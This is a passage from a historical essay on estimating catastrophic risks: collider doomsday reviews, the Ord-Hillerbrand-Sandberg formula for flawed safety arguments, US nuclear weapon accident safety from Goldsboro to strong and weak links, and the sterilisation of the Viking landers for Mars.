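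The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would take part in the reaction and assumed that lithium-7 would not. But the explosion's fast neutrons split lithium-7 and released tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. Ord reports that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Fallout spread much further than planned and sickened people on nearby atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

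Ord compares the wartime work with the Bravo calculation, which contained a serious error even though it came later, took longer and drew on more knowledge of fusion. He argues that a project that might end humanity should have less than a 1% chance of a major mistake in its calculations. By that standard, he is unsure that the wartime physicists managed the risk successfully.

The two calculations had different aims, which weakens the comparison. The figure of 5 megatons was a best estimate, so the actual yield could easily be higher. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller instead chose the worst plausible value at each step. But exaggerating the known reactions gives only limited protection against leaving one out, which was the mistake at Bikini. If a missing reaction had tripled the energy gain in LA-602, the lowest safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to about 0.5, and the energy balance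 would no longer have ruled out a fire. The conclusion would then have depended on the other arguments, mainly that it was impossible to heat enough air.

### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg turned this concern into a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

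P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report usually provides only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of disaster if its reasoning is correct. The second half of the formula covers the cases where the reasoning fails because the theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or the arithmetic contains a mistake.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that one report in a thousand of this kind has a fatal flaw and that, if this one does, the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. Then

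P(*X*) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) = 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The real risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure of one in a billion. Refining the model to reduce the reported figure to one in a trillion would barely change the real risk, since nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

A second argument helps much more. If it is equally reliable and fails independently of the first, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The contribution from flawed reasoning then drops to one in ten billion, and the total to about one in a billion. In practice, two arguments rarely fail independently, because the same people may make the same mistaken assumption in both. The case against atmospheric ignition is strong partly because it rests on very different arguments and evidence: an energy balance, the size of the bomb, the behaviour of stars and, later, laboratory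 measurements.

Ord suggests two ways the Manhattan Project could have found errors despite its secrecy. It could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest possible case against proceeding, and it could have asked a separate group of physicists to analyse the problem from scratch.

One weakness of the formula is that nobody can measure P(*X* | not *A*), so a pessimist can make almost anything look dangerous by choosing a large value. A flawed proof of safety does not make something unsafe. If a feared catastrophe has no plausible mechanism, its probability should be tiny whether or not the safety argument holds. The formula is most useful for showing when a very small published probability cannot be taken at face value.

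### Strangelets and the cosmic-ray argument

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, began colliding gold nuclei at close to the speed of light in 2000. The year before, press reports had suggested that the collider might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Brookhaven's director asked a group of physicists, Busza and colleagues, to assess the danger.

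The physicists gave most attention to strangelets. Ordinary nuclei consist of two types of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contained a third type, the strange quark. Nobody has observed one, but some theories allow them. To be dangerous, a strangelet would have to be stable and negatively charged. It would then attract ordinary nuclei, which are positive, absorb them and grow, and it might eventually convert the whole planet. The physicists thought this very unlikely on theoretical grounds, because strangelets are probably unstable or positively charged, and collisions as hot as RHIC's are a poor way to make fragile lumps of matter.

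Theory alone was a weak basis for a guarantee of safety, because nobody had produced the conditions that RHIC would create. Busza and colleagues therefore looked for a natural version of the experiment, as Bethe had done with the stars. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei. They have struck the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, for billions of years without destroying it. AI Impacts reports that the Moon's survival gave upper bounds on the chance of disaster ranging from one in 100,000 to two in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions.

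The comparison with the Moon is incomplete because cosmic rays hit a stationary target there, so a strangelet would move very fast and might break up before it could do harm. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Dar and colleagues, in a report published by CERN, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. These collisions could also produce slow strangelets, and if those were dangerous, some would fall into stars and make them explode. From the observed rate of supernovae, Dar and colleagues derived an upper bound of two in 100 million on the risk.

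Busza and colleagues also considered whether a collision might push the vacuum of space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. Cosmic rays must have collided many times at places and times from which such a change could have reached Earth by now, and the physicists used this to put the probability below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Survivorship bias weakens this bound. The Moon and distant stars are better evidence, because people could have survived to see a disaster there.

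In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided the bias by using the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters strike a given place less than once in a billion years.

### Kent's objection and the physicists' replies

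In 2000 Kent criticized both reports for treating their bounds as obviously good enough. Dar and colleagues had called two in 100 million "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent replied that, with six billion people alive, a risk of that size equals 120 expected deaths over ten years of operation. No government would permit a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public.

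He worked out a stricter limit from the risks that regulators accept for radiation. The chance of human extinction should be no more than 10⁻¹⁵ a year if only living people count, or 10⁻²² if future generations count too. The second figure assumes that the population stays at ten billion until the sun consumes the Earth.

| Figure | What it represents | Expected deaths among people then alive |
|---|---|---|
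| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Limit that Buck attributed to Compton | 7,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | Busza and colleagues' highest bound | 60,000 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Dar and colleagues' bound | 120 |
| 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Busza and colleagues' lowest bound | 0.12 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ per year | Kent's limit, living people only | 0.000006 per year |

The main answer to Kent is that these figures, like those from the rule of three, are upper bounds and not estimates. Theory suggested that the true risk was far smaller, so multiplying a bound by the world's population exaggerates the expected number of deaths. Busza and colleagues conceded another point. An early version of their paper called the bounds "a comfortable margin of error", but in the final version they declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

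A weaker form of Kent's argument survives the first reply. If physicists rely on theory to show the true risk is far below the bound, the safety of the experiment depends on the theory being right, and the cosmic-ray evidence cannot guarantee the limit he wanted. His proposed limits are also questionable because, by the formula above, a safety argument would need an extraordinarily small chance of error to justify a figure like 10⁻²², and human reasoning about new physics is unlikely to be that reliable.

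Kent also wanted experts to agree on acceptable limits on risk well before any risky experiment, and people with no stake in the experiment to help set them. There is still no such agreement. According to AI Impacts, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has written that his limit for advanced AI might be as high as 2%, if the reward were answers to humanity's greatest questions. That is more than 6,000 times the limit attributed to Compton.

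### The Large Hadron Collider review

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, commissioned safety reviews of its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) well before its first collisions in 2009. John Ellis and colleagues published the second review in 2008, when they could draw on eight years of results from RHIC. RHIC had produced no strangelets, and its collisions had behaved as the standard models predicted. Those models implied that the hotter LHC would be even less likely to produce strangelets.

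Ellis and colleagues calculated that cosmic rays striking the Earth had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC experimental programmes. They gave no overall probability of disaster and concluded that there was no cause for concern.

Some speculative theories allowed the LHC to make microscopic black holes, which should evaporate at once. If they did not, those made by cosmic rays would mostly fly straight through the Earth, whereas the LHC might produce a few slow enough to stay, so the Earth's survival proved little about the LHC's safety. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, whose analysis supported the review, therefore looked at denser targets. They showed that white dwarfs and neutron stars would stop even fast black holes, and that any kind able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed white dwarfs known to be more than a billion years old.

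Four of the five scientists who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN. A panel of outside scientists from CERN's policy committee then examined and endorsed it, and the reasoning was public. This was less independent than Kent had asked for, because the panel advised the organisation that wanted to run the collider. Even so, outsiders could scrutinise the review far more than anyone outside the Manhattan Project could scrutinise the calculations behind Trinity.

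## Preventing accidental nuclear explosions

The physicists at Trinity had to rule out one disaster before a single test, but their successors had to keep thousands of weapons from exploding by accident for decades, in bunkers, trucks, submarines and bombers. Some of the bombers were bound to crash, and nobody could predict every fire, fall and short circuit that might affect a weapon. No accident is publicly known to have caused a nuclear explosion. Weapon designers mostly credit their engineering for this, while several scholars and writers credit luck.

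### The "always/never" problem

A nuclear weapon must explode whenever the president orders it to and never at any other time. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that these requirements conflict, because a switch added to prevent an unwanted explosion can also break and prevent an intended one. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the arming and safety systems of American nuclear weapons.

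Military officers tended to worry more about whether weapons would "always" work when needed. In the late 1950s Sandia proposed a device that would keep a missile's warhead from arming until it detected a real launch. The Army objected that an extra switch would make the warhead less reliable. Sandia staff called these devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes declassified records.

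Keeping a weapon disassembled or locked for safety also meant a crew needed longer to use it, and American commanders feared a surprise attack that would leave no time to assemble or unlock it.

### From separate cores to sealed weapons

The designers of the first nuclear weapons tried to prevent accidental nuclear explosions by keeping the core out of the bomb until shortly before use. Crews inserted the core by hand until about 1951, and from 1952 to 1957 a motor could do it (Donnell, 2011, *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*). Without its core, a bomb could burn or blow apart but could not produce a nuclear explosion. In February 1950, the crew of a B-36 bomber with mechanical trouble dropped their bomb into the Pacific and bailed out. Four similar accidents followed that year, and Weaver judges that none of them risked a nuclear explosion. The motor weakened this protection because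 an accident might start it and insert the core.

From 1957 the United States built nuclear weapons with the core sealed inside. These weapons needed less nuclear material and less maintenance, fitted into missiles and were ready for immediate use. Keeping the core separate had made earlier weapons safe in a "visible and almost absolute manner", according to a Sandia history quoted in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The safety of sealed weapons depended largely on switches that kept electrical power away from the detonators.

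In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that safety controls had reduced the risk of the new weapons exploding by accident to a "negligible factor", and a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability approached zero.

Analysts who estimated the risk were less reassuring. Weaver describes a Defense Department study that recommended limiting the yearly chance of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. The limits were based on the assumption that the public would tolerate such accidents about as often as major earthquakes. Another study put the chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion at one in five per decade if the military loaded its weapons onto aircraft. In 1959 Sandia's analysts concluded that keeping weapons ready for use made safety a matter of "playing percentages".

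### One-point safety

Nuclear weapons contain ordinary high explosive, which a crash or fire can set off. A weapon is one-point safe if a detonation starting at any single point in that explosive produces practically no nuclear yield. The explosion may still scatter plutonium.

Computers in the 1950s could not reliably predict whether a weapon was one-point safe, so designers had to test it. If the high explosive detonated at a single point, a safe design would release essentially no nuclear energy, but an unsafe one might release as much energy as several tons of high explosive. Thorn and Westervelt (1987), in *Hydronuclear Experiments*, report that Los Alamos ran 29 tests of its new designs from 1955 to 1957 and that more than a third were safety tests. In the autumn of 1958, the United States held a last series of tests, devoted almost entirely to one-point safety, before it suspended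 testing on 31 October. Some designs passed, but others failed for reasons nobody yet understood.

In June 1959 Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer of Los Alamos found a likely explanation. A test's result seemed to depend critically on where the explosion started, so a design could pass when detonated at one point and fail when detonated at another. This cast doubt even on the successful tests, and four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958 might not be one-point safe. The military halted some production and severely restricted how crews handled the weapons.

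Los Alamos could not prove a new design without nuclear tests, which the moratorium ruled out, so it turned to hydronuclear experiments. These use real high explosive but so little nuclear material that they release almost no fission energy. As Fermi had done in Chicago, the team started each series well short of a chain reaction and added material in small steps, stopping when it detected that one was beginning. Eisenhower approved the work after his officials promised that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than the energy in a pound of high explosive. Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments in 1960 and 1961, and the largest released nuclear energy equivalent to four-tenths of a pound of high explosive.

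The experiments showed that some weapons needed changes. For one, Los Alamos had "by good fortune" tested a safer version before the moratorium, so the military could refit the weapons it had. Another design, not yet in production, had no tested alternative and had to wait until full testing resumed in late 1961. Thorn and Westervelt used the episode to argue that a test ban is dangerous for a country that relies on nuclear weapons. This gave them a motive to stress how serious the problem was, but the military's reaction in 1959 suggests that they did not invent it.

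In 1963 the requirement was that an accidental explosion must yield no more nuclear energy than four pounds of high explosive, and most people took this to allow a one-in-a-million chance of failure. According to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), officials learned in about 1967 that an explosion starting at one particular point had about a one in 1,000 chance of a larger yield. On paper the design still met the target, because the chance of an explosion starting at exactly that point might also be one in 1,000. Stevens, who had managed safety work at Sandia, objected that multiplying such figures hides the uncertainty in each. In April 1968 the Defense Department tightened the wording to require that the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT be no more than one in a million, wherever the explosion starts.

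That standard applies to a single weapon. In 1960 and again in 1975, scientists at the weapons laboratories worried that an explosion in one weapon might set off others stored or carried beside it. They called this the POPCORN problem.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

In the 1960s the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, kept some B-52s in the air around the clock with sealed hydrogen bombs on board.

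On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two four-megaton bombs fell out. The break-up pulled out safety pins and began an arming sequence that normally required human action. One bomb's parachute opened, and the sequence continued much as it would have in wartime. The bomb did not explode because a switch that the crew controlled was still at "safe". The other bomb's parachute stayed shut, so its sequence stopped earlier. The impact with the ground turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts.

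Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969 and concluded that three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had given no protection. The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013) quotes his description of the fourth as a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He wrote that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role", according to Bateman's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*.

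Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bomb respond better, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. After the crash, the military took all bombs of that type off alert until it had modified them. Stevens knew of no procedure, then or later, for checking that the services installed safety modifications on time.

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain, killing seven airmen. The high explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs detonated on the ground and scattered plutonium. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants. The accident was a real test of one-point safety, and neither bomb produced a significant nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt calculate that such an explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely without the changes that followed the hydronuclear experiments.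 They give no absolute figure, but if the modified bomb only just met the later limit of one in a million, the older version would have had at least a one in 1,000 chance of a nuclear explosion. It would therefore probably have passed the test too.

After Palomares, the Air Force asked a committee under Edward Teller how to reduce the risk further, and the committee recommended studying a mechanical safety device. The Strategic Air Command also flew fewer armed patrols, supposedly because of their cost.

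On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland. The high explosive in its bombs detonated, and crews spent four months removing 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. The United States ended airborne alert the day after the crash. This probably reduced the danger faster than any redesign could have, because it kept armed bombers on the ground.

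### The Walske criteria

In March 1968 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, issued new numerical limits. The old requirement typically capped the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion at one in a million without saying whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Walske saw how bad the figure would look if it applied to each weapon. With about 10,000 weapons, the chance that one of them would explode by accident could be as high as

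10,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 1 in 100

He considered this politically unacceptable. His criteria instead set two limits on each weapon's chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. In normal storage and handling, it must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an abnormal environment, such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. For 10,000 weapons, the normal limit adds up to one in 100,000. The accident limit assumes that the accident has already happened, so designers cannot meet it by arguing that bombers rarely crash.

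Walske expected the change to add nothing to the time or cost of developing a weapon. But Sandia set up a safety department at about this time, and its engineers found they could not tell whether existing weapons met the criteria, because too few weapons had been in accidents to support any statistics.

Tests also showed that burned circuit boards and wires could carry current to places it was never meant to reach. Designers had assumed that in a fire, solder would melt and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would leave the weapon a dud. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) explains that designers had been relying on charred insulation and melted solder to act as a safety device.

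### Strong links, weak links and the unique signal

Within about two years Sandia had a new approach that required engineers to know only how a few critical parts would behave in any accident, not to predict which accident would happen. It relied on three principles, which they called isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

Isolation means surrounding the parts needed for a nuclear explosion with a barrier that keeps out electricity and other forms of energy. A complete barrier would prevent intentional detonation as well as accidental detonation, so the barrier includes a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that blocks energy until it receives the right command.

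Incompatibility means that an accident should not be able to imitate the command to arm the weapon. Many older switches responded to ordinary current from the aircraft, which a loose wire could supply. A strong link is a switch that responds only to a unique signal, a long pattern of pulses that works like the combination of a lock. The weapon does not store the pattern, and the strong link locks itself if it receives a wrong one.

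Inoperability deals with accidents so severe that the barrier eventually fails. Designers choose a part that the weapon needs in order to explode, called the weak link, and make sure it fails before the barrier does. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) compares the weak link to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which must melt long before the steel around it does. In a fire, the weapon should become permanently unusable while the strong link still holds.

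These principles do not by themselves produce a figure of one in a million. By the rule of three, engineers would need about three million tests without a failure to demonstrate that rate for a single device. They therefore use at least two safety subsystems for accidents and aim for a failure rate of one in 1,000 in each, which takes about 3,000 tests. If the subsystems fail independently, the chance that both fail is

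10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

Donnell argues that no number of destructive tests could cover every possible accident, so engineers have to build safety into the weapon and rely on well-understood properties such as melting points.

The independence assumption is the weakest step, because one fire can damage both subsystems at once. Designers reduce this risk by using two different kinds of strong link. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that in the earliest versions the weak link was not always close to the strong link, so a local hot spot might have defeated the strong link before the weak link failed.

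The formula that Ord and his colleagues proposed for flawed safety arguments applies here too. Suppose that one in 1,000 such analyses is wrong, and that a weapon whose analysis is wrong has a one in 100 chance of exploding in an accident. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in 100,000, ten times Walske's limit. One in a million is therefore a design target supported by a good argument rather than a measured risk.

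People could also bypass the devices. Stevens describes a version of the B61 bomb that stood on NATO alert on ageing F-4 aircraft, which could not send the unique signal in flight. He wanted the loading crew to send it as late as possible, but the Air Force chose to bypass the strong link when it loaded the bomb. This left the weapon on peacetime alert without one of its two main safety features.

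### Decades without the new devices

Almost every weapon of the 1970s needed some change to meet the new principles. In February 1974, Sandia engineers asked their senior managers to support refitting older bombs. Two vice presidents objected that refitting them would imply Sandia had been imperfect and would waste money on weapons the military was going to replace anyway.

In November another vice president, Glenn Fowler, put the concerns in writing to the government. He recommended retiring or refitting seven types of aircraft-delivered weapon and, until then, keeping them off alert unless national security absolutely required it. According to Stevens, officials mostly delayed. When Sandia showed two officials its collection of burned and crushed weapon parts, they became angry.

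A formal review then found that nobody could work out how unsafe the older weapons were. Senior officials reasoned that, because no weapon had exploded by accident, they could order more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. Sandia's engineers found this disturbing and identified four weapon types that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but Sandia was still worried about the same four types in 1986.

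By 1990, more than twenty years after Walske's letter, only half of the stockpile had the new safety system. That year, after congressional hearings and a Washington Post report, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney banned B-52s on peacetime alert from carrying one type of short-range missile because of doubts about its warhead. In 1998 Plummer and Greenwood wrote that the oldest weapons still lacked strong links that used a unique signal. Some weapons in the stockpile were then about 30 years old.

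### What 32 accidents can prove

The United States acknowledges 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which produced any nuclear yield. By the rule of three, this record provides little evidence that the weapons met a limit of one in a million. The table treats each event as an independent trial and uses the exact equation for the two shortest records.

| Events counted | Clean trials | 95% upper bound per event | Multiple of Walske's accident limit |
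|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the acknowledged accidents | 16 | 17% | 170,000 |
| All acknowledged accidents | 32 | 9% | 90,000 |
| Schlosser's count of incidents | 700 | 0.4% | 4,300 |

Even if each accident had a one in 100 chance of causing a nuclear explosion, which is 10,000 times Walske's limit, there would be a 72% chance that 32 accidents would happen without an explosion.

The top row is included because many early accidents involved weapons that had no cores and so could not have produced a nuclear explosion. The figure of half is only an illustration. The figure of 700 comes from the journalist Eric Schlosser, who found records of at least that many incidents through freedom-of-information requests. Many of them were probably too mild to test a weapon's safety.

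The official list also omits some near misses. In 1962 four hydrogen bombs came off alert at an overseas base with their safety switches in the armed position. After seven months an investigator traced the cause to a loose nut, which had connected an obsolete circuit to an arming line. The connection bypassed the aircraft's arming control, which was the same type that had kept the bomb at Goldsboro safe the year before. The Defense Department did not classify the event as an accident.

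Between 1961 and 1981, 25 such safety switches operated inadvertently because of faulty equipment or human error, according to Donnell. This count doesn't give a failure rate without the number of switches in service, but it shows that the last barrier at Goldsboro was a kind of device that sometimes failed.

Other warnings went unnoticed at first. In 2008 a maintenance crew in a Wyoming missile silo discovered damage from a fire that had burned five days earlier. The warhead was unharmed.

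### Luck and design

Several writers argue that the good record owes much to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan drew on normal accident theory, which holds that serious failures are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. He found that the American nuclear force had come closer to disaster than its record suggested. Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) centres on an accident in Damascus, Arkansas, in 1980, when a repairman dropped a wrench socket that punctured a missile's fuel tank. The fuel exploded hours later and killed one person, but rescuers recovered the warhead intact. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), the nuclear politics scholar Benoît Pelopidas argues that experts overestimate how well people controlled past nuclear crises.

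The laboratories, by contrast, credit deliberate precautions. Thorn and Westervelt attribute the lack of any nuclear release in the early accidents to measures such as keeping the core apart from the explosive. The National Security Archive acknowledges that even at Goldsboro, the switch worked exactly as its designers intended.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as luck. An engineer had put the Goldsboro switch there deliberately, and the crew had left it at "safe", so design deserves some of the credit. But the design did not rule out a disintegrating aircraft sending current to the wrong wire, as the loose nut did a year later. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary at the time, later said a nuclear explosion had been averted by "the failure of two wires to cross". Nobody can say how likely those wires were to cross, so it is unclear how much luck was involved.

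For the years when crews kept cores apart from their bombs, good practice almost completely explains why there were no accidental nuclear explosions. Luck mattered much more for the sealed weapons of the late 1950s and 1960s. The best evidence of skill from those years is the one-point safety work. Its engineers were lucky to have a safer design ready, but they had found a specific fault and corrected it before the accident at Palomares tested their work.

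Accidents have rarely tested strong links and weak links. The most recent nuclear weapon accident that Weaver lists, at Damascus, happened ten years before even half of the stockpile had the new system. The absence of explosions since then is therefore due in good part to the absence of serious accidents.

The laboratories' own staff supply much of the critics' evidence. Stevens wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". Weaver points out that most engineers of the 1950s and 1960s also believed their designs were safe. Still, confidence in the present stockpile extends beyond the laboratories. Participants at a 2012 workshop held by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Union of Concerned Scientists were generally not very worried about the safety of existing warheads, and thought security and command systems were greater concerns.

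### Accidental war and other countries' weapons

Safety devices inside a weapon cannot prevent an accidental war. If a government launches its missiles because of a false alarm, the order is genuine and the weapons will work as designed. Preventing such a launch depends on warning systems, communications and the judgement of leaders.

An accidental explosion could start a war. Sandia's analysts warned in 1959 that one side might mistake an accident for the opening of a nuclear attack. Sagan showed how this might have happened at Thule, where the B-52 that crashed had been monitoring a radar station that warned of Soviet missiles. If its bombs had exploded near the base, American commanders could have lost contact with the station and the bomber at the same moment, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack.

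All 32 acknowledged accidents involved American weapons. Much less is public about accidents in the Soviet Union, China and other nuclear states, or about the safety devices in their weapons, so the American record is a poor guide to the risk worldwide. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a non-nuclear missile into Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and the National Security Archive notes that such a mistake could lead to a wider conflict.

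The United States has shared some safety knowledge, for example through a defence agreement with Britain. In the mid-1990s, studies by Sandia and a NATO workshop favoured informal exchanges among the five recognised nuclear powers, and Weaver suggests that newer nuclear powers such as India and Pakistan might benefit too. One risk is that a government with safer weapons may feel able to keep more of them ready to fire.

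## Planetary protection: sterilised Mars landers and quarantined astronauts

Unlike an accidental nuclear explosion, bacteria carried to Mars by a spacecraft could permanently change the planet without anyone noticing. Planetary protection aims to prevent spacecraft from carrying Earth life to other worlds (forward contamination) or bringing possible alien life to Earth (back contamination).

Forward contamination, the transfer of Earth life to another world, mainly threatens scientific knowledge. If bacteria from Florida spread on Mars, biologists might never learn whether life had started there independently, and any native organisms might die out. Back contamination, the transfer of alien life to Earth, could threaten people, crops and oceans. Either could be irreversible, because living things multiply and nobody knows how to remove them from a whole planet. Both problems were new in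 the 1960s, and no test could fully reproduce the surface of Mars or an organism nobody had seen.

### Lederberg's warnings of 1957 and 1958

Joshua Lederberg was an American biologist who won a Nobel Prize in 1958 for work on how bacteria exchange genes. *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11*, a history posted on the forum LessWrong, traces his concern with planetary protection to a conversation with the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane in 1957, the year the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. They discussed whether the Soviets might explode a nuclear weapon on the Moon as a show of force, which would have scattered radioactive material over a surface nobody had yet studied.

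Lederberg wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences to warn of a "cosmic catastrophe". He wanted space agencies to sterilise outgoing spacecraft and quarantine returning ones. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Launching a New Science*, the Academy's council issued a statement of concern in February 1958. In *Moondust* that June, Lederberg and Cowie (1958) explained what science stood to lose. They thought biologists might learn as much about the chemical origins of life from lunar dust, undisturbed by air or living things, as they had learned about life's later history from fossils.

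An international committee called CETEX first met in May 1958 to consider the same questions. Its members discussed back contamination but did not think it a serious danger, though they did worry about forward contamination. Time's *Science* reported that year that they hoped the first rockets to the Moon would circle it without landing, and that they saw a reasonable chance that some Earth organisms could survive on Mars or Venus.

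Later in 1958, the international council of scientific unions that had set up CETEX founded the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), which took over the subject. COSPAR adopted its first numerical limits for Mars in 1964, seven years before any spacecraft reached the surface. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliged governments to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. Space agencies generally meet that obligation by following COSPAR's rules, which are not law.

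### A budget for contaminating Mars

No engineer can prove that a spacecraft is free of microbes, so the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman asked how large a risk would be tolerable. Robert Walker, who writes about planetary protection on his own website, reports that they wanted at least a 99.9% chance of keeping Mars uncontaminated while biologists studied it. They guessed that this period would include 60 missions to the surface and 30 flybys or orbiters, which together could have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating the planet.

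NASA's two Viking spacecraft, which were to look for life on Mars, each had a risk limit of one in 10,000, a tenth of the total risk allowed for all missions. If all 90 missions had used that much, the total risk would have been about nine in 1,000. The plan therefore worked only if most missions stayed well below Viking's limit or far fewer flew.

For a single lander, the Coleman-Sagan approach multiplies a chain of factors. In simplified form,

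*P* = *N* × *S* × *R* × *G*

where *N* is the number of living microbes aboard at launch, *S* is the share that survive the journey, *R* is the chance that a survivor gets out onto the surface, and *G* is the chance that it then grows and spreads. Strictly speaking, the product is the expected number of microbes that take hold. When that number is far below one, it almost equals the probability that any of them do.

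### Viking's spore counts and the oven

Technicians assembled the Viking landers in clean rooms and took thousands of samples to count bacterial spores, the dormant form in which some bacteria best withstand heat, dryness and radiation. According to the National Academies' *Approaches to Bioburden Reduction for Lander Missions to Mars*, each lander averaged fewer than 300 spores per square metre and carried fewer than 300,000 in total on its surfaces.

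NASA then sealed each lander in a protective shell and baked it. Every part stayed at 111.7°C or above for 30 hours, and many got hotter. NASA credited this treatment with cutting the number of spores by a factor of 10,000, from 300,000 to 30.

NASA set the growth factor *G* at one in a million. If every remaining spore survived the journey and escaped from the lander, then

*P* = 30 × 1 × 1 × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻⁵

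This is about one in 33,000, which is within Viking's limit. Without the baking, the product would have been 0.3, or 3,000 times the limit. This calculation leaves out microbes sealed inside the lander's materials, whose numbers the project reduced by heating components before assembly. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* describes a more detailed calculation, which gave a risk of 6 × 10⁻⁶ per lander.

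*Post Viking Planetary Protection Requirements Study* (Wolfson, 1977), which draws partly on Wolfson's own experience of the project, describes the difficulty of baking a finished spacecraft. The landers had thick insulation against the Martian night, so the inside heated slowly while the outer parts risked spending too long in the heat. Engineers blew hot nitrogen into the interior and used about 500 temperature measurements on a test model to help find the coldest point of every component. Batteries, gyroscopes and recorders needed special work to survive the heat. The margin for error was very small because the hardware engineers wanted no extra heat and the biologists would not accept too little.

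NASA did not sterilise the orbiters that carried the landers. It assumed that any orbiter that crashed on Mars would contaminate it, so it chose paths and orbits that made a crash very unlikely. For this part of the plan, NASA did not have to estimate how microbes might behave on Mars.

NASA inferred the reduction by a factor of 10,000 from the known heat resistance of one species, *Bacillus subtilis*, rather than measuring it on the landers. Studies of microbes that occur naturally on spacecraft had found a few "hardy organisms" that resisted heat unusually well. According to Wolfson, the project took them into account, although not all of its formal documents mentioned them.

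### Guessing whether microbes would grow

The growth factor, the chance that an Earth microbe would grow on Mars, was much less certain than the spore count. In 1970 a panel of the Academy's Space Science Board said that even the toughest Earth microbe would need enough moisture, nutrients, a temperature of at least 0°C for half an hour a day, tolerable acidity, protection from ultraviolet light and no poisons, all at nearly the same time. The panel put the chance of growth at three in a billion, with less than one chance in 1,000 that the true figure was above one in 10,000. NASA adopted a value between those two figures, one in a million.

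The table shows how much the answer depends on this choice. It uses Viking's spore counts and again assumes that every spore survives and escapes. Viking's limit was 10⁻⁴.

| Growth factor | Where it came from | Result without baking | Result after baking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1970 panel's extreme upper value | 30 | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | NASA's choice for Viking | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1970 panel's best estimate | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
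| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1978 ceiling for most of the surface | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

Even a baked lander fails at the highest value, while an unbaked one passes at the lowest. With the 1978 figure, the calculated risk from an unbaked lander was as low as the risk from a baked one had been with NASA's earlier figure.

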